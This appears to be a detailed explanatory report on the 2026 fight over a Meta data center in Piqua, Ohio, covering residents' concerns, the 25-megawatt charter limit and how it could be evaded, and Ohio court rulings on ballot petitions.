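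The first protest that WHIO covered took place in April, while the commissioners were meeting behind closed doors. Lange told WHIO that the group wanted environmental impact studies and a moratorium on development. She also wanted the company to abandon the project. Rich Spraggs, another protester, said, "It may be a done deal, but we just want to express our disgust."

About two dozen people came that day, and about three dozen came to a second protest in early June. Opponents were still protesting on 6 October, four weeks before the election, according to WHIO's *Protesters voice opposition to Meta data center in Piqua* (2026). The size of the spring crowds was a poor measure of public opinion in the city.

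At the June protest, Lange said the group had hired a lawyer and planned to sue. Dozens of people then met to plan how to stop the development, and WHIO reported that Save Piqua hoped to get an injunction, a court order that would halt the work. It is not publicly known whether the group sued, but the commission still approved the AES Ohio agreement in August.

### Water

The March petition gives no figure for water use. In a second online petition, *Fire the Piqua officials for betraying the community*, unnamed residents who described themselves as farmers wrote that the data center "will consume up to 2 million gallons of water daily". That petition drew about 80 signatures, far fewer than the March petition.

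The figure of two million gallons a day comes from J5, which gave it as the most the campus might use. The company expected to return half of that water to the local system, so the city would lose at most about one million gallons a day. Average use over a year could be much lower, since cooling systems work hardest in hot weather.

Even so, the estimate is high. One of Meta's big Georgia sites has drawn up to 500,000 gallons in a day, according to a New York Times finding cited by WYSU (2025), and the Piqua ceiling is four times that. However, WYSU also reported that Lima, in northwest Ohio, had agreed to supply an undisclosed data center with millions of gallons a day.

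The evidence favors the city on supply for the campus it described in November 2025, since the ceiling is only half of the industrial park's advertised capacity. However, the city offered no outside check of the figures. The company estimated demand and the city estimated capacity, and both wanted the project. The environmental studies that Lange requested could have tested both estimates, but it is not publicly known whether anyone carried them out.

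A larger campus could need much more water. Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, and many data centers remove that heat by evaporating water. Evaporating a million gallons a day removes about 100 megawatts of heat, a plausible load for two buildings totaling 700,000 square feet. But the unnamed data center customer in PJM's grid filing, probably Meta, asked for 1,400 megawatts. Removing that much heat by evaporation alone would take about 13 million gallons a day, more than three times the park's advertised capacity.

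The water estimate and the electricity request therefore probably describe different campuses, unless the company planned to cool most of its computers with little water. Closed systems can do this by recirculating water and blowing the heat into the outside air, but they need more fans and electricity. Katie Koehler Wagner, a resident who spoke at Save Piqua's strategy meeting, warned that "they're going to expand". The grid filing partly supports that warning, and the city's assurances about water covered only the company's original estimate.

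The March petition's author also feared contamination of the city's water. There is less evidence for this concern, and neither petition offers any that this campus would pollute the river. City of New Albany's *Resident Questions* says that some data centers in that city purify their water before using it for cooling and discharge cleaner water than they received, while others use ordinary tap water and return it without adding chemicals. In both cases the water goes to Columbus's sewage treatment system, and each data center needs an industrial wastewater permit to connect. New Albany has data centers in its business park, so it is hardly a neutral source, but its account shows where pollution controls apply. In Piqua, the returned water would enter the city's own sewers, so the terms of any permit would be very important.

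Spraggs expected water bills to rise as well. Under the project's terms, the company would deposit the estimated cost of the new pipes in advance, so bills probably would not rise at first. A more realistic risk is that the campus closes early and leaves Piqua to maintain large mains and a water tower with one fewer big customer to help pay for them.

### Electricity bills

"I know our electric rates are gonna go up," Spraggs told WHIO in April. Rates were already going up, but the city's proposed increase is poor evidence against the data center because the consultants who calculated the new rates left the project out of their projections.

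The data center could still affect household bills through the regional grid. As of May 2026, the PJM filing did not name who would pay for about $568 million of the planned grid work. If AES Ohio's contract makes the data center customer pay the whole amount, as the utility said its contracts do, one of the main risks to households largely disappears. Otherwise, other users of the region's transmission lines, possibly including Piqua's households, could have to share the cost. Those households are not AES Ohio customers, but the city's utility buys most of its power from elsewhere and brings it in over the same grid.

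In 2025 Ohio regulators approved special terms for data centers served by AEP Ohio. Those customers must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, according to the Office of the Ohio Consumers' Counsel. For example, a data center that reserved 100 megawatts and used only 40 would pay for 85. This discourages companies from reserving more than they need and reduces the chance that households will pay for equipment built for a data center that never reaches its planned size. The terms do not apply to AES Ohio, a different utility, so Piqua's residents would have to rely on the terms of AES Ohio's own contract.

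Neither arrangement addresses the wholesale price of power, which rises for every buyer in the market if demand grows faster than the supply from power plants. Piqua Power System would eventually have to pass a lasting increase on to its customers. A 1,400-megawatt campus would draw roughly 150 times the average use of all Piqua's homes combined. But the risk depends little on the campus's exact location. If it were built one town away, it would compete for the same electricity, and Piqua would get none of the company's payments.

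The fear of higher bills is therefore reasonable, but there is no public estimate of how much this campus would add to a household's bill in Piqua. Residents also lacked the most basic figure for making one, since Piqua's presentation did not say how many megawatts the campus would use. When people in nearby Springfield asked this about a proposed data center, its developer, 5C Data Center, said it would use at most 150 megawatts and that the local grid could handle the load without outages. The City of Springfield published the answer. These were the company's claims about its own project, but they gave residents a number to check.

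### Noise, generators and air quality

The person who wrote the March petition was mainly worried about construction noise. Construction would take three to five years, with more than 1,000 workers on site at the busiest stage, so a good deal of noise was close to certain, though it would end. A finished data center makes noise for much longer, largely from cooling equipment, which runs day and night, and from backup generators, which keep the computers on when the grid fails and have to be run from time to time for testing.

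People living near data centers elsewhere have reported constant humming and air pollution from diesel generators, according to WYSU. Trenton tried to prevent such problems by creating a separate zoning district. Its city manager, Marcos Nichols, said the council did so because the city expected a data center to operate differently from ordinary industry. He described a building set farther back from the property line, behind an eight-foot bank of earth with trees on top. Piqua's 2024 zoning ordinance set no noise or setback standards specific to data centers, so the general rules for heavy industry applied.

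Distance could reduce noise where the ordinance does not. If the 607 acres formed a square, a building in the middle would stand about 2,500 feet from the edge. In the open, sound from a single source drops by about six decibels each time the distance doubles. A fan would therefore be about 18 decibels quieter at 2,400 feet than at 300 feet, which is a large difference.

That is the most favorable case. A bigger campus would need many more fans and generators, and some would have to be closer to the boundary. Cooling that uses less water could require even more fans. It is not publicly known how many generators Meta planned to install, how often it would test them, or how loud the campus would be at the nearest house. Noise is a real problem at other data centers, but nobody has shown how serious it would be in Piqua.

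Save Piqua also listed light pollution and property values among its concerns. Both depend on details such as the lighting plan and the distance to particular houses, and the evidence on the Piqua site is not enough to settle either question.

### Farmland

The loss of farmland is much more certain. The site covers 607 acres, and once a company has graded a field and put in roads, pipes and foundations, nobody is likely to farm it again. The farmers behind the second petition described this as the destruction of "generational farmland". They did not say where their land was, so it could be inside the site or next to it.

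Farmers elsewhere in Ohio made the same objection. Angela Huffman, a sixth-generation farmer, leads Farm Action, a watchdog group that tracks the concentration of corporate power in agriculture. The group took up data centers because of their effect on farmland, according to The VW Independent's *Data centers go 0-for-21 on the ballot* (2026). Huffman then collected signatures against a project about ten miles from her farm, outside Upper Sandusky. The proposed power plant and data center would have occupied 146 acres together, less than a quarter of the area of the Piqua site.

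The land was heading toward industrial use with or without Meta, which weakens Save Piqua's case. The city marked the area for growth in 2007, and the data center site is only about half of the planned industrial park. Stopping the data center would not turn the fields back into protected farmland. A warehouse or factory could be built on the same land, with more trucks and possibly more noise.

Another development on the site would probably bring more jobs, which gives opponents a stronger argument. The data center campus would have one permanent job for every 12 acres. A city with limited flat land beside an interstate can reasonably ask whether a data center is the best use of it, even if the city has already decided that the land will no longer be farmed.

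### Jobs and public revenue

The city expected the campus to have 50 permanent jobs paying more than $100,000 a year. That is few for an employer that would take up so much of Piqua, where Evenflo had 606 workers in 2018, but it is not unusually low for a data center. EdgeConneX promised 32 jobs in New Albany for an investment of the same size, $1 billion. Construction would employ far more people than the finished campus, but only for a few years, and it is not publicly known how many of them would come from Piqua.

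Fifty jobs paying $100,000 each would create a payroll of $5 million. Each percentage point of city income tax on that payroll would raise $50,000 a year, a small sum for a city budget. Construction wages could temporarily add more. The financial case for the project therefore depended mainly on the payments the company had agreed to make. With two qualifying buildings, these would total $1.47 million a year before inflation, or about $72 per resident.

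That would be new money for the general fund, so the claim that the project would benefit the city's finances is sound. But the city may not have gotten a good deal, because ordinary property tax on valuable buildings could have raised several times as much for the city, schools and county together. Huffman complained that tax breaks and weak local protections had left the system "tilted in favor of big tech". A defender of the Piqua agreements could answer that the city, schools and county would collect no tax from a data center built somewhere else. That answer is fair if Meta had another site ready and would have left over the taxes, but neither has been publicly established.

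### Meta's pledge and the case for the project

Meta pledged $8 million for emergency equipment and staff. Meta's Richie Kurtzman called the grant "an investment to support the people who serve the community" in the letter outlining it. Meta also said it would invest $1 billion directly in the region if the project went ahead, according to the city's announcement in This Local Life.

Fire Chief Lee Adams gave the most concrete account of how the city would use the money. Some of its fire trucks and ambulances were near the end of their service lives, and Adams said the pledge would let the city catch up on "overdue" replacements. New vehicles would still take several years to build, but the department could start the process as soon as the commission gave its approval. Adams also said the money would "supplement, not supplant" local income tax, meaning the city would add Meta's money to its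 existing fire department spending rather than cut that spending.

Acting Police Chief Dave Thomas also expected the police to benefit, through better systems and training that the city "would otherwise not have". Rick Byron, the city's safety services director and interim manager, stressed that Piqua could meet some of these needs without relying only on its own resources. All three officials had a professional interest in the money, but they also knew their departments' needs better than almost anyone else in the debate.

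Meta's offer of $8 million to Piqua was large by the company's own standards. Since 2011, Meta had given more than $75 million through its existing programs to schools, nonprofits and community groups near its data centers, an average of about $5 million a year across all locations. The offer equaled more than five years of the payments Meta had agreed to make for two buildings, but less than 1 percent of the campus's $1 billion cost.

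The announcement did not include payment dates or a breakdown of the $8 million between equipment and staff. Firefighters, unlike a fire truck, must be paid for every year, so if much of the grant went to new positions, the city would have to find another way to fund them after the money ran out.

"I don't think it's a gift," Lange told WHIO-TV about Meta's pledge. She called it "very insulting" to present the pledge that way and described the expense as Meta's "own liability". She seems to have meant that a huge industrial site creates new risks for firefighters and police, and that its owner should pay for dealing with them. The argument has some force, since a data center full of batteries and electrical equipment can require a demanding emergency response. But Adams was describing vehicles that were already wearing out, which the city would have had to replace with or without Meta. The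 grant could cover both kinds of expense, and without a list of purchases there is no way to tell how much would go to each.

The pledge, including the new ambulances, also could not resolve Lange's main objection. She told the station that she would prefer clean water, clean air and farmland, and did not want residents to fear losing homes they had put their whole lives into.

Vice Mayor Frank DeBrosse's argument for the project was more about the direction of the city than the 50 jobs. DeBrosse said that the city had waited too long for outside investment and that its "best days are in front of us". The vice mayor also said that the reason for running for office was not to "accept the status quo". A company as large as Meta might encourage others to consider Piqua, and the new water and sewer lines could serve other businesses in the industrial park. Piqua's flat population helps explain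 why this appealed to a commissioner. However, no other employer had publicly tied its plans to Meta's arrival, so the wider growth was a hope, unlike Meta's payments, which were written into a contract.

Some residents agreed with DeBrosse. Karl Beck told opponents at Save Piqua's strategy meeting in June that the data center would be an economic driver. He said that they meant well and that he had compassion for them, WHIO reported. Three weeks before the vote, WHIO's *Special election in Piqua to address Meta data center and council recalls* (2026) still described local opinion as mixed.

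### Objections to how the city decided

Save Piqua complained about the commission's conduct as often as it talked about the campus itself, and a resident could share that complaint while accepting every assurance about water and electricity. At the June protest, Lange told WHIO that "we've been ignored" and that the city had gone ahead with a project residents did not want. The complaint is sometimes summed up as "people want their town back", but those words do not appear in either online petition or in WHIO's reports on the April and June protests. Lange's remark is the closest match, and both express the view that residents had lost control over a decision that would change the city for decades.

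The record supports much of this. City staff presented the project the same evening the commission voted on it, and the nondisclosure agreement kept the company's name from the public for nine more months. The city published a web page about the project, but WHIO was still describing the page as new in June 2026, seven months after the vote. By then the commission had already made most of the decisions.

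The farmers focused their petition on the word "emergency", which they called "a convenient label to bypass public scrutiny and avoid our votes". *Project Klondike, explained* (2026), an unsigned guide to the development, also describes the approval as an emergency measure. The commission did pass the tax ordinance that way, which in Ohio often prevents a referendum. The farmers were right that the label could deprive them of a vote. Their claim about the motive is harder to prove, because governments also use emergency measures to meet deadlines in business deals. But Piqua had spent years preparing the site, so a reader could fairly ask why the matter had become urgent.

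Other critics saw the dispute as part of a larger problem of corporate power. One was Move to Amend Miami County, a local branch of a national campaign to end constitutional rights for corporations. In its *Statement Supporting Area Residents Concerned about Proposed Data Centers* (2026), the group pointed out that Amazon, Microsoft, Palantir, Meta and Google's parent company had spent $57.9 million lobbying Congress in 2025. That spending has little bearing on Piqua, where the important decisions were up to a city commission, and the group offered no evidence that Meta had spent money to influence the commissioners.

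In the city's defense, the commission voted in public, and officials said they respected the right to protest. Much of the organized opposition also came late, though people can hardly organize against a project before they know about it. The March petition appeared four months after the main vote, and nobody spoke about the data center clause when the commission changed the zoning code in 2024.

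Earlier disclosure and a slower vote might have saved some of the commissioners' support, but Meta would probably still have faced a hard campaign over the data center itself. Huffman, speaking about Ohio generally, said there would have been less opposition with "a level playing field from the start", according to an Ohio Capital Journal article that The VW Independent republished. However, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Gallup poll, published in May 2026, in which about 70 percent of Americans opposed building data centers in their own areas. Most of those people had never dealt with Piqua's commission or its nondisclosure agreement.

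## What the 25-megawatt limit measures and rules out

The full text of Piqua's amendment is not readily available, so it is unclear whether the 25-megawatt threshold applies to each building or to a whole site, and whether it includes power that a company generates for itself. The amendment may restrict only construction, or operation too, and it may contain exceptions.

*Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (Costello and Nissley, 2026) listed Piqua among the communities that voted to restrict "hyperscale developments", a phrase that fits a size limit better than a total ban. Other Ohio measures with the same threshold give some idea of how Piqua's might work, but they don't show what Piqua's charter now requires.

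### How similar measures define a data center

The most detailed wording comes from a proposed amendment to the Ohio constitution, titled "Prohibition of Construction of a Data Center". Journal-News' *New data center ban amendment proposal to start gathering signatures* quotes its definition of a data center as a facility "used primarily or exclusively for digital information services" whose "aggregate monthly demand or peak load" exceeds 25 megawatts. The amendment would prohibit building one or modifying an existing building to house one.

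The threshold is part of the definition of a data center, so under this wording a 20-megawatt building full of servers would not legally be one. This may explain why short descriptions of such measures often sound like total bans. For instance, the Supreme Court of Ohio (2026) said a charter amendment in Trenton, a city in southwest Ohio, would prohibit building data centers there. Nissley (2026) explained in *Data centers are on the ballot in Trenton* that the measure covered only those over 25 megawatts.

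Trenton's voters approved that limit by 80 percent to 20, according to Knobel's (2026) *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts*. In Sunbury, north of Columbus, residents proposed a charter amendment with the same title as the statewide proposal, 1808Delaware (2026) reported. Residents of Johnstown, northeast of Columbus, also petitioned for a limit, but too late to have much chance of getting it on the November ballot. The Reporting Project's *Petition to ban large scale data centers in Johnstown has enough signatures* describes the petition's terms, which differ from the statewide proposal's in a few important ways.

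| Measure | What it restricts | How it counts the 25 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio constitution (proposed) | New construction and the conversion of existing buildings | Aggregate monthly demand or peak load |
| Trenton charter | Construction within the city limits | Over 25 megawatts |
| Johnstown charter (proposed) | Construction of several types of data center, including those above the limit | Combined monthly demand from any energy source |

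"Demand" has a technical meaning here. Utilities usually calculate a large customer's monthly demand by averaging its power use over short intervals, often 15 or 30 minutes, and taking the highest average in the month. Peak load can never be lower than that average, so if exceeding either measure brings a site under the statewide ban, peak load is the stricter test. For example, a site whose highest half-hour average was 24 megawatts would still be over the limit if its load briefly reached 26.

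The statewide and Trenton measures both restrict construction, so a data center already running could presumably stay open. An unbuilt data center has no load to measure, so officials would have to judge it by its plans, such as how much power the company had requested from the utility or the capacity of the transformers it wanted to install.

A half-built data center is harder to classify. Barry Blankenship, who led the Trenton campaign, said in July that the amendment would not stop one already under construction there, according to WYSU's *Trenton residents seek to put data center ban on November ballot* (2026). But after the vote, Nissley reported in *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (2026) that the result had put that project's future in question.

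### Where the number came from

Five residents of southwest Ohio filed the statewide proposal on 16 March 2026, several months before the November votes. Their campaign was Ohio Residents for Responsible Development, better known as Conserve Ohio. One of the five, the attorney Austin Baurichter, helped write the petition. Blankenship belonged to both the statewide and Trenton campaigns, which is one way the 25-megawatt threshold could have spread from the state proposal to city charters. Piqua's threshold probably came from the state proposal too, but its drafters haven't publicly confirmed this.

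Attorney General Dave Yost certified the proposal's title and summary on 26 March. In the certification letter, Ohio Attorney General's *Prohibition of Construction of a Data Center* (2026), he found only that they were "fair and truthful" statements of the amendment. He added that he was not judging whether the amendment was constitutional or enforceable. If approved, the amendment would become Section 36a of Article II of the state constitution, according to Ohio Attorney General's *Title and Summary Certified* (2026).

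On 2 April the Ohio Ballot Board voted unanimously to treat the proposal as a single measure. Splitting it would have at least doubled the signatures the volunteers needed. They still had to collect 413,487 valid signatures by 1 July, according to WYSU's *Proposed amendment to ban huge data centers in Ohio* (2026). That meant about 4,600 a day for 90 days. The campaign expected to need close to 700,000 because officials reject many signatures.

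K99.1FM's *Ohio Attorney General certifies ‘Prohibition of Construction of a Data Center’ proposal* gave different figures, 780,000 signatures by the end of August. State rules support the earlier deadline. Ballotpedia's *Ohio Prohibition of Data Center Construction Amendment (2026)* (2026) says signatures are due 125 days before the election, which was 1 July. The August date may come from a separate deadline for state officials to finish checking signatures, 65 days before the election.

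Henry reported in *Ohio proposed constitutional amendment to ban data centers* that the campaign missed the 2026 ballot and is now aiming for 2027. The organizers do not have to start again, because Ohio lets petitions circulate indefinitely. But the number of signatures they need will change, because it is 10 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor, and Ohio elected a governor in November 2026. They must also collect signatures equal to 5 percent of that vote in each of at least 44 of the state's 88 counties, so they cannot rely on strong opposition in a few towns.

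Blankenship defended the limit to K99.1FM, calling 25 megawatts "the only size data center we really need" for phones, laptops and Facebook. This is a weak account of how those services work, because Facebook runs in Meta's own large data centers, many of which draw far more than 25 megawatts. People in Ohio can use it wherever those data centers are. The argument makes more sense as a claim about fairness, that a town can have the internet without hosting the largest data centers. Organizers also said that Ohio's roughly 200 existing data centers were enough for the state.

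Another possible source of the threshold is AEP Ohio's special electricity terms for large data centers, which regulators approved in 2025. Those terms also apply to new data centers above 25 megawatts, and the phrase "monthly demand" resembles the language of electricity rates. This is a guess, since Blankenship's explanation did not mention AEP Ohio and the organizers have not publicly credited its terms.

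Critics of the amendment objected to the lost investment more than to the exact threshold. The data center industry warned that the amendment would put Ohio at a competitive disadvantage, WYSU reported. Bobby Angst, who manages an electricians' union local, told the Journal-News that data centers were bringing back demand for electricians. A study by the Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation credited the industry with more than $1 billion in state and local tax revenue in 2024, but only $260 million of that was a direct contribution, according to WYSU. The amendment would not close existing data centers, so much of this revenue would continue, but the state would lose the revenue from large projects that companies could no longer build.

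### Why "25 megawatts a month" is wrong

Henry and WYSU both used some form of the phrase "25 megawatts a month", which probably comes from "monthly demand" in the amendment's definition. A utility can record a customer's highest demand once a month, but that figure is still a rate, like the top speed a driver reaches in a month. OSU Farm Office (2026), an agricultural law service at Ohio State University, used the more accurate phrase "peak monthly load".

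The mistake matters because a reader could easily take the phrase to mean 25 megawatt-hours a month, which is what 33 homes use at Piqua's average of 750 kilowatt-hours each. A data center limited to that amount could draw only about 34 kilowatts on average, roughly a quarter of what one current AI server rack needs. A site running steadily at the actual 25-megawatt limit would use about 730 times as much.

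### The limit in homes and server racks

A site drawing 25 megawatts around the clock for a year would use 219,000 megawatt-hours:

25 megawatts × 8,760 hours = 219,000 megawatt-hours

A home using 750 kilowatt-hours a month uses 9 megawatt-hours a year, so the same electricity would supply about 24,300 homes, nearly three times as many as Piqua has.

Conserve Ohio's organizers said that 25 megawatts could power roughly 25,000 homes, according to the Indiana radio station WOWO. Piqua's figures support that estimate, but the number depends on how much electricity each home uses. If each home used 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, roughly the national average, 25 megawatts would power about 21,000. A data center would also run below its peak some of the time. If its average draw were 80 percent of the limit, it would use 175,200 megawatt-hours a year, enough for about 19,500 homes at Piqua's average.

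The number of AI computers that 25 megawatts can run depends on how much power each rack, or cabinet of servers, needs and what share of the site's power goes to cooling and electrical losses. A rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips draws about 130 kilowatts, and newer designs can draw considerably more. An ordinary rack of business servers might draw 10 kilowatts. The table uses 10 percent for cooling and losses at an efficient site and 20 percent at a less efficient one.

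| Power per rack | Racks if cooling and losses take 10 percent | Racks if they take 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kilowatts (ordinary servers) | 2,250 | 2,000 |
| 130 kilowatts (current AI rack) | 173 | 153 |
| 200 kilowatts (denser AI rack) | 112 | 100 |

A site with 153 AI racks would have about 11,000 Blackwell chips. That is a substantial computing center for a university or a small company, but far too small for the leading AI developers, which train their models on many times more chips.

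The limit applies to electricity, so it does not cap the amount of computing a data center does or the land it takes up. If a future chip did twice as much work with the same power, a 25-megawatt data center could do twice as much computing without breaking the rule. A company could also spread 25 megawatts of older, less dense servers across a very large building.

K99.1FM reported that the statewide proposal also required buildings to be under 5,000 square feet. The definition in the Journal-News has no such condition. A 25-megawatt data center of that size would use 5,000 watts per square foot, an extraordinary density. The floor-space rule would stop almost every commercial data center long before it approached 25 megawatts, so the power limit would hardly matter.

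### What stays legal

Most organizations that run their own computers use far less than 25 megawatts. A hospital server room with 50 ordinary racks, for example, would need 500 kilowatts for the racks at 10 kilowatts each. If cooling and electrical losses took 20 percent of the room's total power, the total would be 625 kilowatts, or one-fortieth of the limit. A bank, a local internet provider or a small company renting out server space could run a facility several times larger and still comply.

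A hospital would have a second defense under the statewide wording. Its main business is treating patients, so the hospital as a whole is not "primarily or exclusively" for digital services, even if it has a large server room. A university could make the same argument about its campus, though a separate building that held only computers would be harder to defend. Universities would rarely exceed 25 megawatts anyway, because only the largest scientific supercomputers, such as El Capitan at a government laboratory in California, draw around 30 megawatts.

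Unless the charter amendment also changed Piqua's 2024 zoning ordinance, that ordinance still governs data centers below the limit. A 20-megawatt data center would remain a permitted use on heavy industrial land, with no noise or setback standards specific to data centers.

The ban clearly excludes the hyperscale data centers that prompted these campaigns. The data center that Prologis, a real estate company, is building in Trenton has a planned capacity of 250 megawatts, ten times the limit. If 20 percent of that power goes to cooling and losses, the rest could run about 1,500 current AI racks. A customer requested an even larger load near Piqua, probably for Meta's project.

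### Possible ways around the limit

The statewide definition covers facilities with a load "greater than" 25 megawatts, so a data center of exactly 25 megawatts would be legal. If the rule applied to each building separately, a developer could split a 250-megawatt campus into ten legal buildings on the same site. The split might cause few technical problems, because fiber-optic cables can connect nearby buildings closely enough for them to work together.

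The words "aggregate" in the statewide proposal and "combined" in Johnstown's suggest that officials should add loads together, but neither word explains which loads belong together. Ten buildings with one owner, one fence and one substation look like a single facility. The answer is less obvious if ten companies own the buildings, each on its own parcel with its own electric meter. A stronger rule would add together the loads of all data centers on neighboring land that share an owner, a customer or major equipment. Without the text of Piqua's amendment, there is no way to tell whether it has such a rule.

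Generating power on site raises a different problem. Suppose a data center needs 60 megawatts and gets 40 from its own gas turbines. It would draw only 20 megawatts from the grid, so a utility meter at the edge of the property would read below the limit. Batteries could also lower the reading for short periods. Johnstown's proposal addresses this by counting power from any energy source. The term "peak load" in the statewide proposal probably covers such a site too, since load ordinarily means the power that equipment uses, wherever it comes from. A company could still argue that "demand" means what the utility measures. If Piqua's limit counted only grid power, it might encourage companies to install turbines, which would add to the noise and air pollution that residents feared.

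Companies often advertise a data center's size as the power available to its computers, leaving out cooling. If 20 percent of the total went to cooling and losses, a data center with 25 megawatts for its computers would draw about 31 megawatts. The statewide definition refers to the facility's load, which probably means the larger figure. Officials would therefore need to ask for the total instead of relying on the advertised capacity.

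A data center that complies when it opens could later exceed the limit, possibly without a new building. For example, a 20-megawatt data center might have 1,600 ordinary racks using 10 kilowatts each, with cooling and losses using the other 4 megawatts. Replacing 34 of those racks with 130-kilowatt AI racks would push the total above 25 megawatts if cooling and losses grew in proportion. The owner could argue that replacing computers is not construction.

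Under the statewide wording, a building below the threshold is not yet a data center, so changes that take it above the threshold could count as modifying an existing building to house one. That argument would be most convincing if the owner had to add transformers, power lines or cooling equipment, and weaker if the building had spare capacity from the start and workers only had to install new racks. A rule based on the load the equipment could support, instead of the load on opening day, would prevent much of this later growth past the threshold. So would a limit on operating load, with regular reports of peak load from the owner.

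The simplest way around a city's limit is to build outside the city. Piqua's charter does not govern the surrounding townships. Trenton's vote blocked a plan for the city to annex 600 acres for an Amazon data center, Nissley reported, but refusing to annex land does not by itself forbid building on it. A developer outside the city would still need electricity, probably water and sewer service, and zoning approval where the township or county requires it. Near Piqua, the lack of city water and sewer lines could be a serious obstacle. Conserve Ohio's amendment would prevent developers from avoiding the limit this way, because the same 25-megawatt limit would apply inside and outside the city.

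## The petitions, the special election and the result

Opponents of the data center needed one petition for the ban and another for each of the three commissioners they wanted to remove. Save Piqua had submitted all four petitions by the time the city named Meta in August 2026. The ban and the recalls had to meet different requirements because the Ohio constitution governs petitions to amend a city charter, while Piqua's charter has its own rules for recalls.

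### What it would take to repeal the ban

The day after the vote, WHIO described the ban as a charter amendment. Residents could instead have proposed an ordinance, since Piqua's charter lets 500 registered voters propose any ordinance that does not appropriate city money. Three of the five commissioners could later have repealed an ordinance, but even a unanimous commission cannot repeal a charter amendment.

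Under the Ohio constitution, either two-thirds of a city's governing body or a petition from residents can put a charter change before voters (quoted in Ohio Court of Appeals, 1990). On a five-member commission, two-thirds means four members.

Even if the three commissioners who replace the recalled members all wanted to lift the ban, they would need a fourth vote to schedule an election, and a majority of voters would then have to agree. Residents could petition for repeal without the commission's support, but they would also need a majority of voters. In Urbana, residents began petitioning for a ban on hyperscale data centers on 7 July. That ban could also be reversed only by another ballot issue, according to WYSO's *Two Urbana residents start petitions in response to data center dispute* (2026).

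This protection also makes mistakes harder to fix. If Piqua's 25-megawatt limit has a loophole, or blocks a building nobody meant to ban, the commission cannot correct the wording without another election.

### How a charter amendment reaches the ballot

The Supreme Court of Ohio's *State ex rel. Blankenship v. Trenton City Council* (2026) explains the procedure, which applies across the state:

1. Residents collect signatures from the city's voters. They need at least 10 percent of the number of votes cast in the last regular city election.
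2. They file the petition with the city, and the county board of elections checks the signatures.
3. If there are enough, the city's governing body must pass an ordinance sending the amendment to voters. The constitution requires it to do so "forthwith", which the court reads as "immediately".
4. The election takes place between 60 and 120 days after the ordinance passes.

Cities can add steps that do not conflict with the constitution, but a commission cannot refuse to hold the vote because it dislikes the amendment. Piqua's commissioners therefore had to let residents vote on banning the kind of project the commission had approved.

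The number of signatures Save Piqua needed depended on turnout in November 2025, a figure that is not readily available. In the city election two years earlier, one of nine proposed charter amendments, on special police officers, drew 4,668 votes (Baird, 2023). If turnout was similar in 2025, the ban petition needed roughly 470 signatures.

| Petition in Piqua | Signatures required | What happens next |
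|---|---|---|
| Initiated ordinance | 500 | The commission considers the ordinance first |
| Charter amendment | About 470, if turnout in 2025 matched 2023 | The commission must send the amendment to voters |
| Recall of one commissioner | 1,250 | Voters decide whether to remove the commissioner |

By that estimate, residents needed slightly fewer signatures to change the city's constitution than to propose an ordinary law. The number of valid signatures on the ban petition is not readily available either.

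The 60-to-120-day rule means the commission must have passed its ordinance between 6 July and 4 September 2026 for a vote on 3 November.

### The Trenton ruling

In Trenton, the dispute over the ban petition came down to the meaning of the word "electors". The constitution requires signatures from 10 percent of a city's electors. Residents filed their petition on 8 July, and the county board of elections found 336 valid signatures. Whether that was enough depended on which people the city counted:

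| Basis for the 10 percent | Number in Trenton | Signatures required |
|---|---|---|
| Registered voters | 8,197 | 820 |
| Votes cast in November 2025 | 1,277 | 128 |

The council used registered voters as the measure and refused on 3 August to send the amendment to the ballot. Three days later, five residents, including Barry Blankenship, asked the state supreme court for a writ of mandamus, a court order that makes officials carry out a legal duty. One of their lawyers, Austin Baurichter, had also helped write the statewide petition.

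The council had a reasonable argument, since "elector" ordinarily means in law a person entitled to vote, whether or not that person does. But another section of the same article of the constitution bases the percentage on "the total vote cast at the last preceding general municipal election". The court said on 1 September that judges must read the two sections together, so the residents needed only 128 signatures.

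The council also relied on home rule, the power of Ohio cities to run their own local affairs. Trenton's charter refers to the section on electors but not the one on votes cast, so the council argued that the city did not have to follow the second. The court answered that a city charter cannot override the state constitution.

The company building a data center in Trenton joined the case on the council's side. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce and the Ohio Municipal League, which represents cities and villages, filed briefs supporting the council. The company and the league asked the court to abandon its earlier decisions if those decisions favored the residents. The court had accepted the registered-voter rule in 1995, but it reversed itself a year later and confirmed the change in 2002 and 2015. All seven justices agreed that the Trenton residents should win, though two joined only the paragraph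 applying the 1996 decision to the case.

A practical objection to this rule is that low turnout in one election makes it easier for a small group to force another. Turnout in Trenton's 2025 election was under 16 percent, so 128 people, fewer than 2 percent of registered voters, could force a vote on the city's constitution. However, signatures only put a question on the ballot, and a majority still has to approve it.

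The residents wanted the court to order a vote on 3 November 2026, but it ordered only that Trenton hold a special election within the 60-to-120-day period, which let the council choose a later date. The court did not require the November date because regular city elections in Ohio take place in odd-numbered years, and the November 2026 election was a state election.

Friday 4 September, three days after the ruling, was the last day that left the required 60 days before the November election. A representative of county prosecutor Mike Gmoser delivered a letter at a council meeting saying there was still time to act, according to WCPO's *Trenton passes data center ban to November ballot for voters to decide* (2026). The council put the ban on the ballot.

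The ruling probably made little difference in Piqua. Save Piqua had already submitted its petition, and the commission had to act by 4 September. The court was also applying an old rule. WVXU (2026) reported in August that the state's form for these petitions already based the 10 percent on votes cast. The decision may have discouraged a late challenge to Piqua's petition, but the opinion does not mention the city, and no such challenge is publicly known.

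### The Ashville ruling

The other case concerned a referendum. In April 2026, the village council of Ashville, south of Columbus, approved a tentative agreement with EdgeConneX, which planned two data centers and a natural-gas power plant on village property. The council declared the resolution an emergency, and the agreement exempted the project from the village's moratorium on data centers.

Laura McNamara-Smith and other residents collected enough signatures for a referendum. April Grube, the village's fiscal officer, refused to pass their petition to the county board of elections. Her reasons were that the resolution was an emergency measure and that it was an administrative action. Ohio voters can overturn legislative decisions by referendum but not administrative ones, which carry out existing policies.

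The state supreme court rejected the emergency claim that summer, according to Court News Ohio's *Village Must Submit Data Center Referendum to County Board of Elections* (2026). A council has to give voters specific reasons for an emergency. Ashville's resolution used the standard wording about public peace, health and safety, then added that the project should not be delayed unnecessarily. An ordinary resolution would have taken effect in 30 days, and the village had not explained why that wait would cause a problem. It also could not supply better reasons afterward.

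The court ruled that Grube, the village official who had withheld the petition, had no authority to decide whether the agreement was legislative or administrative. The court did not settle that question itself. It ordered Grube to send the petition to the county board, which could still keep the referendum off the ballot.

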